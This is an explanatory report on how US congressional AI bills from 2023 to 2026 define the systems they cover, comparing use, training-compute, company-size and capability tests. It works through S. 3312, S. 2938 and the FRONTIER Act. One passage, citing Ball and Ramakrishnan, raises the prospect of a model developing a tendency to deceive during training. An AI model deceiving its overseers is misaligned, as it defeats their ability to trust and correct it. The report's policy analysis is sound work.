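# Definitions of frontier, advanced and critical-impact AI in federal bills since 2023

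## How a bill decides which AI systems it covers

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have proposed laws that would regulate some artificial intelligence systems but not others. Depending on the bill, companies would have to register with a regulator, test a model before release, report accidents, or keep the means to switch a model off. No sponsor wants to impose these duties on every spam filter and chess program, so each bill needs a coverage test, a passage that separates covered systems from the rest. It usually appears near the front, under the heading "Definitions". The test can matter more to a company than the duties themselves, because a company outside it has no duties under the bill.

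Sponsors have labeled the covered systems "critical-impact", "advanced" and "frontier" AI, among other things. None of these labels has a settled technical meaning. Each bill defines its own, and two bills can apply the same label to different systems. By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the main proposals with a coverage test had become law by early December 2026.

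### The layers of a definition

Most of these coverage tests have three nested parts: a broad definition of artificial intelligence, a narrower class of systems or models within it, and a description of the person or company that must comply. The nesting is easy to miss because drafters list defined terms alphabetically. For example, the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists "artificial intelligence", "foundation model", "frontier developer", "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" among many other terms. In that draft, a frontier model is a kind of foundation model, which is a kind of AI model, and a frontier developer is a company that makes frontier models.

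The definition of artificial intelligence does little to narrow which systems a bill covers. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines it, roughly, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans define. That includes credit-scoring programs as well as chatbots. Small differences in wording can still affect coverage. The 2020 act closely follows a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. In November 2023, the OECD revised its version, adding "content" to the list of outputs and dropping the condition that humans define the objectives. The maker of an image generator could argue that the 2020 definition doesn't cover it because a picture is not a prediction, recommendation or decision, but the addition of "content" rules out that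 argument under the OECD's revised definition.

Within that broad class, a bill singles out either systems or models. A model is the product of training, a large file of numbers called weights that turns an input into an output. A system is a working product built around one or more models, with an interface, filters and perhaps a database. The choice matters because one model can be part of thousands of systems. The duties in S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, apply to an "advanced artificial intelligence system", while those in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) apply to a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model".

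A hypothetical rule shows how each word affects coverage: "The developer of an artificial intelligence system trained with more than 10^26 operations shall test the system before release." (10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.) Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model above that threshold, a software firm adapts it into a medical assistant with a little extra training, and a hospital gives the assistant to its doctors. The rule clearly applies to the laboratory. It also applies to the software firm if adapting a model counts as developing a system, which the drafter could ensure by adding "or modifies" to the definition of developer. If the rule said "deployer" instead of "developer", the hospital would have to do the testing. If it said "used in medical diagnosis" instead of "trained with more than 10^26 operations", it might no longer cover the laboratory, but it would cover a two-person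 company with a small X-ray classifier. And if "artificial intelligence" means only machine learning, none of these versions covers a diagnostic program built from hand-written rules.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June 2026, defines a "frontier developer" partly by revenue, which must be above $50 million gross. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which use revenue only to define a "large frontier developer". A start-up with revenue of $20 million that trains a frontier model would be a frontier developer under the state laws and owe the basic duties. It would not be a frontier developer under the draft, even though the draft defines a frontier model the same way.

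Other definitions affect only what a covered company must do. The same comparison found that, unlike the state laws, the draft's definition of "catastrophic risk" did not require harm to come from a "single incident". Fifty-one deaths in separate accidents over a year could therefore count. The narrower bill that the draft's sponsors introduced in July, H.R. 9925, restored the single-incident condition, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

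### Training compute, foundation models, developers and deployers

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a total and not a speed: a slow computer that runs for a year can reach the same figure as a fast one that runs for a week. For the most common kind of language model, engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

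Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^26, operations. An AI chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second might sustain 40% of that. At that rate, 25,000 chips would need a little under four months to reach 10^26. A developer can do this arithmetic before training starts, which is a large part of why the measure appeals to drafters.

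A bill can also require that a covered system be a foundation model, which is a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Large language models are the most familiar example. This requirement excludes specialized models that a compute threshold alone would cover. For example, a model that only forecasts weather could in principle use enough training compute to pass the threshold, but it would not be a foundation model.

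Broadly, a developer builds an AI system and a deployer puts it to use. OpenAI is both when it trains a model and offers it to the public as ChatGPT. A bank that rents the same model to screen loan applications is only a deployer. Each bill distinguishes the two differently, and firms that further train someone else's model are hard to classify. The Great American AI Act draft defines a term related to these cases, "material modification".

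### Four coverage tests

Drafters have used four criteria to decide which AI systems a bill covers: the system's use, its training compute, the size of the company behind it, and its capabilities.

Under a use test, coverage depends on the decision or activity for which someone uses the system. S. 3312, a Senate bill of 2023, applies one such test to systems that help decide who gets housing, work or credit, and another to certain biometric, infrastructure and criminal justice systems. A use test focuses on the uses that can directly harm people, such as denying a loan or making an arrest. But the same model can be covered in one use and not in another, and nobody can know whether it is covered until someone deploys it. The test suits general-purpose models poorly because they are not built for a particular use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI,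 recommended that the sponsors of S. 3312 add advanced general-purpose systems to the bill's "critical-impact" category.

Under a compute test, a developer can tell before a model exists whether the bill will cover it, so duties can start during training. However, compute measures the effort that goes into a model, and only evidence from outside the bills can settle whether models that take more effort tend to be more dangerous.

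Some bills use company size, measured in revenue or in spending on AI, mainly to spare small firms and academic laboratories. This test does not depend on the features of any particular model. Size can be nearly the only test a bill uses. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to AI companies generating at least $500 million a year, according to a POLITICO report reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026). Size can also sort companies that another test already covers. *The FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) divides developers into tiers, and each higher tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. The bill defines an "assessment" as a review of a "very large frontier developer" by a licensed outside body, so only the top tier is subject to that review.

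Most sponsors worry about what an AI system can do, and a capability test addresses that most directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use one to define the "artificial superintelligence" that they want to ban. Part of their definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A developer may not know whether the law applies to it until someone measures that performance, and by then the system already exists.

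A bill can require all of these tests to be met, which narrows its coverage, or any one of them, which broadens it. H.R. 9925 applies only when its tests for compute and company size are both met. Under the earliest bipartisan proposal of the period, meeting any one test was enough.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023

On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. It was a short statement of principles, not a bill, and its text is preserved as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policy documents. The senators proposed a licensing regime in which companies would register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or "models used in high-risk situations". They gave GPT-4 as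 an example of the first and facial recognition as an example of the second.

The requirement is to "register", which is weaker than the heading. A company can register by informing an authority, without waiting for the permission that a license requires. But the framework's next sentence treats registration as part of the licensing requirements, and the press took the proposal as a true licensing scheme. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) describes a new government body that would restrict work on models like GPT-4 to license holders. To get a license, a company would have to test its models for potential harm before deployment and disclose failures after launch.

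"Sophisticated general-purpose" is a rough capability test that relies on an adjective and one example where a later bill would have a threshold, while "used in high-risk situations" is a use test. Because the senators joined them with "or", a GPT-4-class model would need a license even if it were used only for low-risk tasks such as writing poems, and so would a tiny face-matching program. With "and", the proposal would have covered only powerful general models in high-risk uses.

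Both halves of the sentence concern companies that develop models, so a police department that bought a facial recognition product would not have had to register. The product's maker would have had to, because of how its customers chose to use it. This mismatch is common when a bill covers systems based on their use but places the duty on developers.

Two years later, the same senators introduced S. 2938, which dropped the high-risk category and replaced "sophisticated" with a threshold of more than 10^26 operations.

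### The main proposals

Sponsors roughly moved from tests based on use in 2023 to tests based on compute in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 they tried compute combined with company size and, separately, capability. The latest two proposals came in the week of November 30, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the regulator each proposal would create and the regulator's powers, but not the test for which models would be covered. Labels in quotation marks in the table are the bills' own.

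| Proposal | Sponsors | Term defined or group covered | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312, Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (November 2023) | Sen. John Thune (R), with Sen. Amy Klobuchar (D) and others | "Critical-impact" and "high-impact" AI systems | Use |
| S. 5616, Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (December 2024) | Sen. Mitt Romney (R) and others | "Covered frontier artificial intelligence model" | Chiefly compute |
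| S. 2938, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Sens. Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | "Advanced artificial intelligence system" | Compute |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft (June 2026) | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | "Frontier model", "frontier developer" | Compute and company size |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | "Frontier model", with tiers of developer | Compute and company size |
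| H.R. 9917, AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Reps. Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | The most advanced models of AI companies generating at least $500 million a year | Chiefly company size |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (announced September 2026) | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I) and Rep. Greg Casar (D) | "Artificial superintelligence" | Capability |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (week of November 30, 2026) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | "Frontier models" | Not given by Hashim and colleagues |
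| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Advanced AI models | Not given by Hashim and colleagues |

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, reviving an idea from 2023.

### From draft to law

A proposal becomes a bill when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. It then gets a number, which starts with "H.R." in the House and "S." in the Senate, and goes to a committee. The copy of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Representative Lieu's website, printed on July 13, predates its introduction and has blanks for the number and committee. The U.S. Congress record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23.

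Most bills stop in committee, but a committee can amend a bill and vote to report it, meaning to send it to the full chamber. The Commerce Committee did this with S. 3312, which Thune introduced in November 2023. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, reported the bill on December 18, 2024, according to the official record of the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*. The committee had replaced the whole text with a substitute, so the U.S. Congress print of the reported bill contains two sets of definitions, the original one struck out and the new one after it. Anyone who quotes the first set is quoting words that the committee deleted. A committee usually explains what it meant by its terms in a written report, but FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, records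 that this bill came "without written report".

After that both chambers must pass identical text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

Before introducing a bill, members can publish a discussion draft to collect comments, but neither chamber can vote on it. Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would preempt state laws, displacing them with federal law, for three years. Seven weeks later they introduced H.R. 9925, which grew out of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Sanders–Casar proposal was at an even earlier stage when the two announced it on September 3. The Office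 of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called it "forthcoming legislation", and the definition appeared in a one-page-style summary, the same office's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Each Congress lasts two years, from January 3 of one odd-numbered year to January 3 of the next, and a bill that has not become law by the end lapses, however far it has advanced. Romney introduced S. 5616 on December 19, 2024, fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) now lists it as defunct. S. 3312 also lapsed when that Congress ended, although it had committee approval. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. After that, a sponsor who wants to continue has to reintroduce the bill under a new number and can change its definitions.

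## Critical-impact and high-impact systems: coverage by use

S. 3312 has the most detailed use test of the main proposals. Its lead sponsor, Senator John Thune of South Dakota, wanted guardrails "for the highest-risk AI applications", according to *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (Office of Senator John Thune, 2024). The bill labels the biometric, infrastructure and criminal justice systems it covers "critical-impact" and those that decide who gets a home, a job or a loan "high-impact". Fechner and two colleagues at the law firm Covington wrote that the bill, introduced in November 2023, was one of the first with specific text on AI testing and use across industries.

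Both definitions changed in committee. Thune's original wording is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that the committee approved an amended bill by voice vote on July 31, 2024. The substitute it reported that December is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act* (2024).

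### The critical-impact definition

Under the substitute, an AI system is critical-impact only if it meets four conditions. It must be deployed for some purpose beyond defense and intelligence. It must be "used or intended to be used" in making a decision. The decision must concern biometrics, infrastructure or criminal justice. The use must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate constitutional rights.

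The first condition exempts systems deployed "solely" for the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency. The exemption depends on the customer, so defense contractors are not automatically exempt. A face-matching product sold to both the Army and a city police department would not qualify unless each installation counts as a separate system, which the bill doesn't specify.

"Used or intended to be used" means that either actual use or intent is enough. Intent matters because the first duty must be met before deployment, when nobody is using the system yet. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) objected that intent is very hard to prove, especially for general-purpose technology with no obvious intended use. The institute wanted the definition to also include reasonably expected uses, but the committee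 did not change the phrase.

The system must then make a decision, or "substantially replace or facilitate" human discretion, in one of the three fields. "Facilitate" is the broadest of these verbs and covers software that only flags a record or ranks options for a person who makes the final choice.

The biometric field covers the collection or analysis of a person's biometric data by an identification system without that person's consent. This includes scanning a crowd live and searching stored footage later, but not unlocking a phone with the owner's face, because the owner agreed to it. Read literally, the clause covers a system that helps decide whether to collect or analyze biometric data, and it is unclear whether the matching program itself qualifies. The sponsors presumably meant to include it.

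The infrastructure field covers only operational components involved in directly managing critical infrastructure. It includes a program that balances the load on a power grid but not one that prepares the utility's bills. The criminal justice field takes its broad definition from a 1968 crime-control statute and covers everything from policing and prosecution to prisons and parole. The substitute limits this field to the actions of governments and their contractors.

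The last condition excludes many systems that meet the first three. The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a shop that scans its customers' faces without asking may break a state privacy law but does not usually violate a constitutional right. Its system would be critical-impact only if it posed a significant risk to safety.

### The high-impact definition

The high-impact definition has the same defense exemption but covers different decisions. Under the substitute, a high-impact system is one "specifically deployed" to make a decision, or substantially replace human discretion, about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, government services or insurance. The definition covers a program that rejects rental applications on its own but, because it omits the word "facilitate", probably not one that gives a landlord a score to weigh against references.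 The bill has no measure of how far the landlord can rely on the score before the program has substantially replaced her judgment, so a company could keep a person nominally in charge and argue that the definition does not apply.

This definition also requires that the use either pose a significant risk to safety or violate rights under the Constitution "or Federal law". Without that last phrase, the rights condition would hardly ever apply to private landlords or lenders, because their duties not to discriminate come mainly from statutes such as the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

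The substitute defines the term again in a section under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, would write guidelines to help federal agencies oversee high-impact systems. This second definition leaves out the words "or Federal law". The omission, which looks like a drafting slip, means that the definition for agency oversight covers fewer systems than the one for company reports.

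### Duties under each label

The main duty of a high-impact system's deployer is to send the Secretary of Commerce a transparency report before deployment and every year afterwards. The deployer must also update the report after a material change in the system's purpose or in the type of data it handles. The report covers how the organization manages AI risk, what the system is for, and the expected costs and benefits. A deployer that fails to file has 15 days after a notice from the Secretary before it can face penalties. The substitute also requires the Secretary to treat a deployer as compliant, without a report, if its risk policies already follow the rules or supervisory guidance of another federal agency. Banks could benefit most because federal agencies supervise them closely.

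Organizations that deploy critical-impact systems have heavier duties. They must complete a risk assessment at least 30 days before deployment, update it at least every two years, and send the Secretary a report within 90 days of completing each assessment. A company that finishes its first assessment exactly 30 days before deployment can therefore run the system for 60 days before the report is due. The Secretary can ask for more information but cannot keep a system off the market based on the report.

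The deadline in the 2023 text depended on when the organization made the system "publicly available". A control program inside a power station may never become publicly available, so its operator could have argued that no assessment was due before the program was deployed. The substitute closed this gap by also tying the deadline to deployment.

The organization must also certify that a critical-impact system meets federal standards for testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The Commerce Department would write these standards after the bill became law. The substitute removed "self-" from the heading "self-certification of compliance", but companies would still certify their own compliance. The Future of Life Institute called this "companies grading their own homework" and recommended independent assessment. Because the standards did not exist yet, the Congressional Budget Office's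 *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) could not determine whether certification would cost the private sector more than $200 million, the threshold in the federal law on unfunded mandates. It expected the reporting duties to cost little.

Both labels carry the same penalties. A violation can cost a deployer up to $300,000 or twice the value of the product, whichever is greater, and the Secretary can bar an intentional violator from deploying such systems. The law firm DLA Piper's *US senators introduce bill to establish AI governance framework* (2023) noted that far more systems would be high-impact than critical-impact, so the transparency reports might have the larger effect.

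### Changes between the 2023 and 2024 texts

The committee changed almost every element of the two definitions. Some changes widen coverage and others narrow it.

| Element | November 2023 text | December 2024 substitute | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in decisions | Makes decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect" | Makes a decision or substantially replaces human discretion; for critical-impact systems, also facilitates it | Wider |
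| Purpose of a high-impact system | "Specifically developed" for listed decisions | "Specifically deployed" for them | Wider for general-purpose models |
| Biometrics | Collection without consent | Collection or analysis without consent | Wider |
| Infrastructure | All critical infrastructure, plus space-based infrastructure | Six listed sectors, subject to a Homeland Security determination | Narrower |
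| Criminal justice | Criminal justice in general | Actions of governments and their contractors | Narrower |
| High-impact fields | Housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance | The same, plus government services | Wider |
| Rights | Significant risk to constitutional rights | Violation of constitutional rights; for high-impact systems, also of rights under federal law | Narrower, apart from the addition of federal law |
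| "Significant risk" | A combination of four qualities | Any one of several alternatives | Wider |

The phrase "legal or similarly significant effect" resembles one in European data protection law, where the effect is on a person. In the 2023 critical-impact definition, the effect had to be on the collection of biometric data, the operation of infrastructure or criminal justice. It is unclear what a legal effect on the operation of a power grid would be. The substitute requires only a decision "regarding" one of the fields, and the decision no longer has to be important.

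Replacing "developed" with "deployed" makes coverage depend on the deployer's purpose instead of the developer's. A general-purpose chatbot is not built specifically to screen tenants, so a landlord who used one for that could have argued that the 2023 definition did not apply. Under the substitute, coverage depends on the landlord's decision to use it that way. The change could also exclude a few systems from coverage, such as a program built to judge loan applications but used by a university only to study bias.

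The new definition of "significant risk" may be the largest expansion. The 2023 text defined it as "a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration risk". On the natural reading, a risk needed all four qualities. A grid-control program with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a deadly blackout would then fall outside the definition, because the harm is severe but improbable. The Future of Life Institute objected that many major AI risks are of this kind, and asked the sponsors to drop "a combination of" and change "and" to "or".

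The committee's substitute defines a significant risk as a risk of harm that is high-impact, severe, high-intensity *or* long-duration. A high probability of harm that is only substantial also counts. The definition sets no minimum probability for the more serious harms. Taken literally, it makes even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident a significant risk, and few developers of programs that control a railway or a chemical plant could claim a lower chance.

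On rights, the committee narrowed the definition instead. The 2023 definitions covered a system that posed a significant risk to constitutional rights, whereas the substitute covers one whose use "violates" them. This makes the label hard to apply in advance. A police contractor must complete its assessment before deployment, but on this ground it owes one only if the system's use will violate the Constitution. A contractor that expects no violation would conclude that it owes no assessment, and one that does expect a violation should not deploy the system.

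The institute had seen a milder form of this problem in the original bill. The assessments are meant to measure how risky a system is, but the bill requires them only if the system is risky. A company could avoid an assessment by claiming that it expected no significant risk. The institute recommended striking this condition and presuming that any system in these fields is risky, but the committee kept the condition.

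The substitute also narrowed the range of infrastructure covered. The federal government recognizes sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, but the substitute lists only transportation, energy, electricity, communications, manufacturing, and the supply of water and hazardous materials. It leaves out finance, healthcare, food and emergency services, among others. Even in a listed sector, infrastructure is covered only if the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined that it is critical.

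Together, the amendments made the bill stronger on physical danger but weaker on civil liberties. Within the six sectors, the definition now covers almost any system that helps control equipment whose failure could hurt people. A system that threatens someone's rights but not their safety is harder to cover than before.

### Why the duties fall mainly on deployers

A use test tends to lead to duties for deployers, because they choose the use. The company that trains a general-purpose model may not know whether a customer will use it to sort job applicants or to write recipes. Wang, Barocas and two co-authors (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that the original builder may not know how or why someone later fine-tunes a model (adapts it with extra training), and that the person fine-tuning it may not know how it was built.

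S. 3312 deals with this by requiring developers to give deployers information for their reports or assessments. Under the substitute, a developer that supplies a covered system must describe the system's training data, size and architecture, its known or reasonably foreseeable risks, and the uses the developer permits or prohibits.

Tech Policy Press' *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* defends a similar division of labor. If the company making a decision has all the information it needs, regulators can apply every requirement to that company, which simplifies oversight. According to the article, however, developers are likely to resist handing over their models. They may prefer to keep a model on their own servers and charge customers for each query, which also protects their intellectual property. S. 3312 requires documents but not the model itself, so a deployer might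 still have to test a system it cannot inspect.

Neither text treats someone who is "solely an end user" as a deployer, but only the substitute defines the term. It defines an end user as a customer that gets a system from a deployer, leaves it substantially unmodified, and can rely on the deployer's report or assessment. If a software firm runs a tenant-screening service for landlords, the firm is a deployer and files the report, and its subscribers don't have to. A landlord who adapts a general-purpose model to screen tenants is herself a deployer.

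The bill places lighter obligations on developers than on deployers. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to share the duties for critical-impact systems because they are best placed to find and fix risks early. It also noted that the bill's definition of "developer" excludes anyone who is also a deployer, which could free a company that does both from a developer's obligations. The committee kept the exclusion but added a section under which an entity that is both owes both sets of duties. Under the bill's definitions no such entity can exist, but a court would probably apply the new section anyway, since it would otherwise have no effect. Even so, the fines in the substitute apply only to deployers.

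The bill also leaves a gap for government bodies, because the assessment and certification duties apply to a "critical-impact AI organization", which must be nongovernmental. A police department has no duty to assess a face-matching system it runs itself, even if the system is critical-impact, but a contractor running the same system for the department does. The Congressional Budget Office found no mandates on state or local governments in the bill. This suggests that a state agency using AI to decide on benefits would not have to file transparency reports either, although "government services" is now a high-impact field.

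### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Another federal bill applies a use test to more systems but fewer companies. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2164, is the latest version of a proposal that the privacy group EPIC (2025) has supported since its first introduction in 2019. It covers "critical decisions", including those about education, employment, utilities, financial services, healthcare, housing and legal services. Decisions about cost and terms count as well as decisions about access, so a program that only sets a borrower's interest rate is covered. The bill defines an "automated decision system" as any computation whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". The software need not be AI or replace human judgment, and the definition could describe a spreadsheet. The bill limits coverage by company size, and does not require that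 a system endanger safety or violate rights. A company that uses such systems for critical decisions is covered if it has more than $50 million in average annual receipts, has more than $250 million in equity value, or uses identifying information on more than a million consumers, households or devices for automated decisions. A vendor with more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value is covered if it "reasonably expects" a customer of that kind to use its product for critical decisions. The vendor test is close to the wording that the Future of Life Institute wanted in S. 3312. Covered companies would have to assess the effects of their systems on consumers and send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission each year. The commission's usual jurisdiction excludes banks, however, so a bank's own lending software would fall outside the bill. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability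 Act of 2025* showed no action on S. 2164 between its referral to committee in June 2025 and September 2026.

### Regulating uses or regulating models

The Future of Life Institute wanted general-purpose systems in the critical-impact category because a definition based on use can miss them. These systems can develop abilities that nobody trained them for, and someone may use one to manage infrastructure even if its developer never planned for that. The institute argued that any general-purpose system above a certain level of capability is inherently risky, and that developers should test it before release whatever its intended use. It suggested including every system more capable than GPT-4, which would have covered few models in early 2024 but would cover a great many now.

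The substitute partly addresses this objection, because a general-purpose model counts as high-impact once someone deploys it to make a listed decision. But the model is not covered before deployment, or when people use it outside the listed fields. If a criminal used a chatbot to write malware, for example, the company that trained the chatbot would not have to file a transparency report.

Supporters of use rules reply that the law has usually worked this way. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argued that no single law regulates how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. He was writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI developers and so has an interest in the answer. The programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), argued that if the creators of general-purpose tools are liable for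 what others do with them, only big companies with large legal teams can afford to create such tools. Howard wanted rules for high-risk areas instead, and named healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. S. 3312 covers all three to some extent.

Some conservatives who were wary of regulation also supported this approach. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised Thune's bill as "narrowly targeted" and said it avoided "innovation-killing overregulation". Kara Frederick, who directed its technology policy center, said the bill prioritized transparency in high-risk settings while leaving room for innovation.

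Wang, Barocas and their co-authors reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They start from predictive AI, which developers build for one task, such as scoring loan applicants. These systems raise similar concerns, including discrimination and a lack of explanation, wherever people use them to make decisions, so one set of rules can cover hiring, credit and housing. A generative model, by contrast, can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and each use has its own dangers. A law that covers all these uses at once must rely mostly on technical features such as compute and model size, which are poor proxies for many of the harms. They argue that the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Test results for a model on its own are also often a poor guide to how it will perform in a particular hospital or bank.

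The burden of compliance is harder to judge. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, warned that regulating use means checking "everyone's 'use' of everything", which would naturally end in universal surveillance. A rule for the technology leaves the paperwork to the laboratory. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, called Mowshowitz's argument "a serious misunderstanding". But Ball later made a related point about cost in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, where Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that use rules can be as onerous as model rules, and often more so, because compliance costs discourage businesses from adopting AI. The number of regulated organizations supports their argument, since they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, whereas S. 3312's high-impact label could apply to employers,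 insurers, landlords and schools across the country.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that rules based on use can deal with the most serious risks. If a model develops a dangerous ability or a tendency to deceive, it will probably do so during training, when there is no use to regulate. They expect any technical threshold for regulating models to become outdated, so they would rather regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful systems. Their proposal excludes narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognize faces.

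Much of this disagreement is about which harms the law should prevent. The use test suits harms such as unfair loan refusals, which come from how a lender uses a model rather than from the model's general abilities. But if a model can help build a weapon, a report from its deployer would come too late. By 2026, three states and the European Union had statutes for the most capable general-purpose models, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. California's law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, regardless of what customers use it for.

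## Advanced AI systems: coverage by training compute alone

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, has the simplest compute test in Congress. It covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Coverage does not depend on the system's use or capabilities, or on the size of the company behind it.

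S. 2938 covers a very different set of systems from S. 3312. A program that scores defendants for bail hearings could be critical-impact under S. 3312, but S. 2938 would not cover it because training it takes only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. A language model above that threshold is an advanced system even if its owner uses it only for a low-risk task such as writing greeting cards. A start-up that trains one has the same duties as OpenAI. The maker of a specialized model that predicts the shapes of proteins also has those duties if training the model takes enough compute, because the bill does not require a foundation model.

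The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which includes both a model and a product built around it. Suppose a chatbot sends each question to one of three models, each trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. No single model is above the threshold, but the total for the program, 1.2 × 10^26, is. The bill has no rule on whether to add the figures.

The threshold counts "integer or floating-point operations". Developers mostly train models with floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions and very large or small numbers. Some chips can also use integers, so if the bill counted only floating-point operations, a developer could do part of the work in integers and leave it out of the total. Precision doesn't affect the count, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers, which takes more computing resources.

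### Working out the total

The rule of thumb for training compute counts about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the estimate includes only these active parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

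6 × 10^12 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25 operations

The model's initial training uses 9 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the threshold. The developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes successful answers more likely. If this stage takes 20% as many operations as the first, it adds 1.8 × 10^25. The total is then 1.08 × 10^26, which makes the model an advanced system if the later training counts toward the threshold.

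S. 2938 does not expressly state whether compute used in later training, such as reinforcement learning, counts toward the threshold. California's SB 53 expressly counts compute used for reinforcement learning and other changes the developer makes after the original training run. Still, the better reading of S. 2938 is that later training counts. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so it is training in the ordinary sense, and the bill doesn't limit the count to the first stage or to a single run. If later training didn't count, a developer could also stay below the threshold by moving more of the work into that stage.

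It is less clear which operations within reinforcement learning count as training. Much of the work consists of running the model to produce attempts, and this changes no parameters by itself. The bill's definition of "computing power" supports counting it anyway, since it includes resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models. A developer could reply that the threshold applies to a system "trained using" computing power, and that only the operations that adjust the parameters train it. If producing attempts takes half of the operations in the second stage, the answer decides whether the bill covers the model:

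| Operations counted | Total | Advanced system? |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| First stage, plus the half of reinforcement learning that adjusts parameters | 9.9 × 10^25 | No |
| First stage, plus all of reinforcement learning | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes |

The word "trained" keeps the operations used to run a model from counting toward the threshold, as they could if the definition of computing power were read alone. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so this model would use another 10^25 operations in processing five trillion tokens for customers. If those operations counted, a model just below the threshold could become an advanced system through ordinary use, which the sponsors are very unlikely to have intended.

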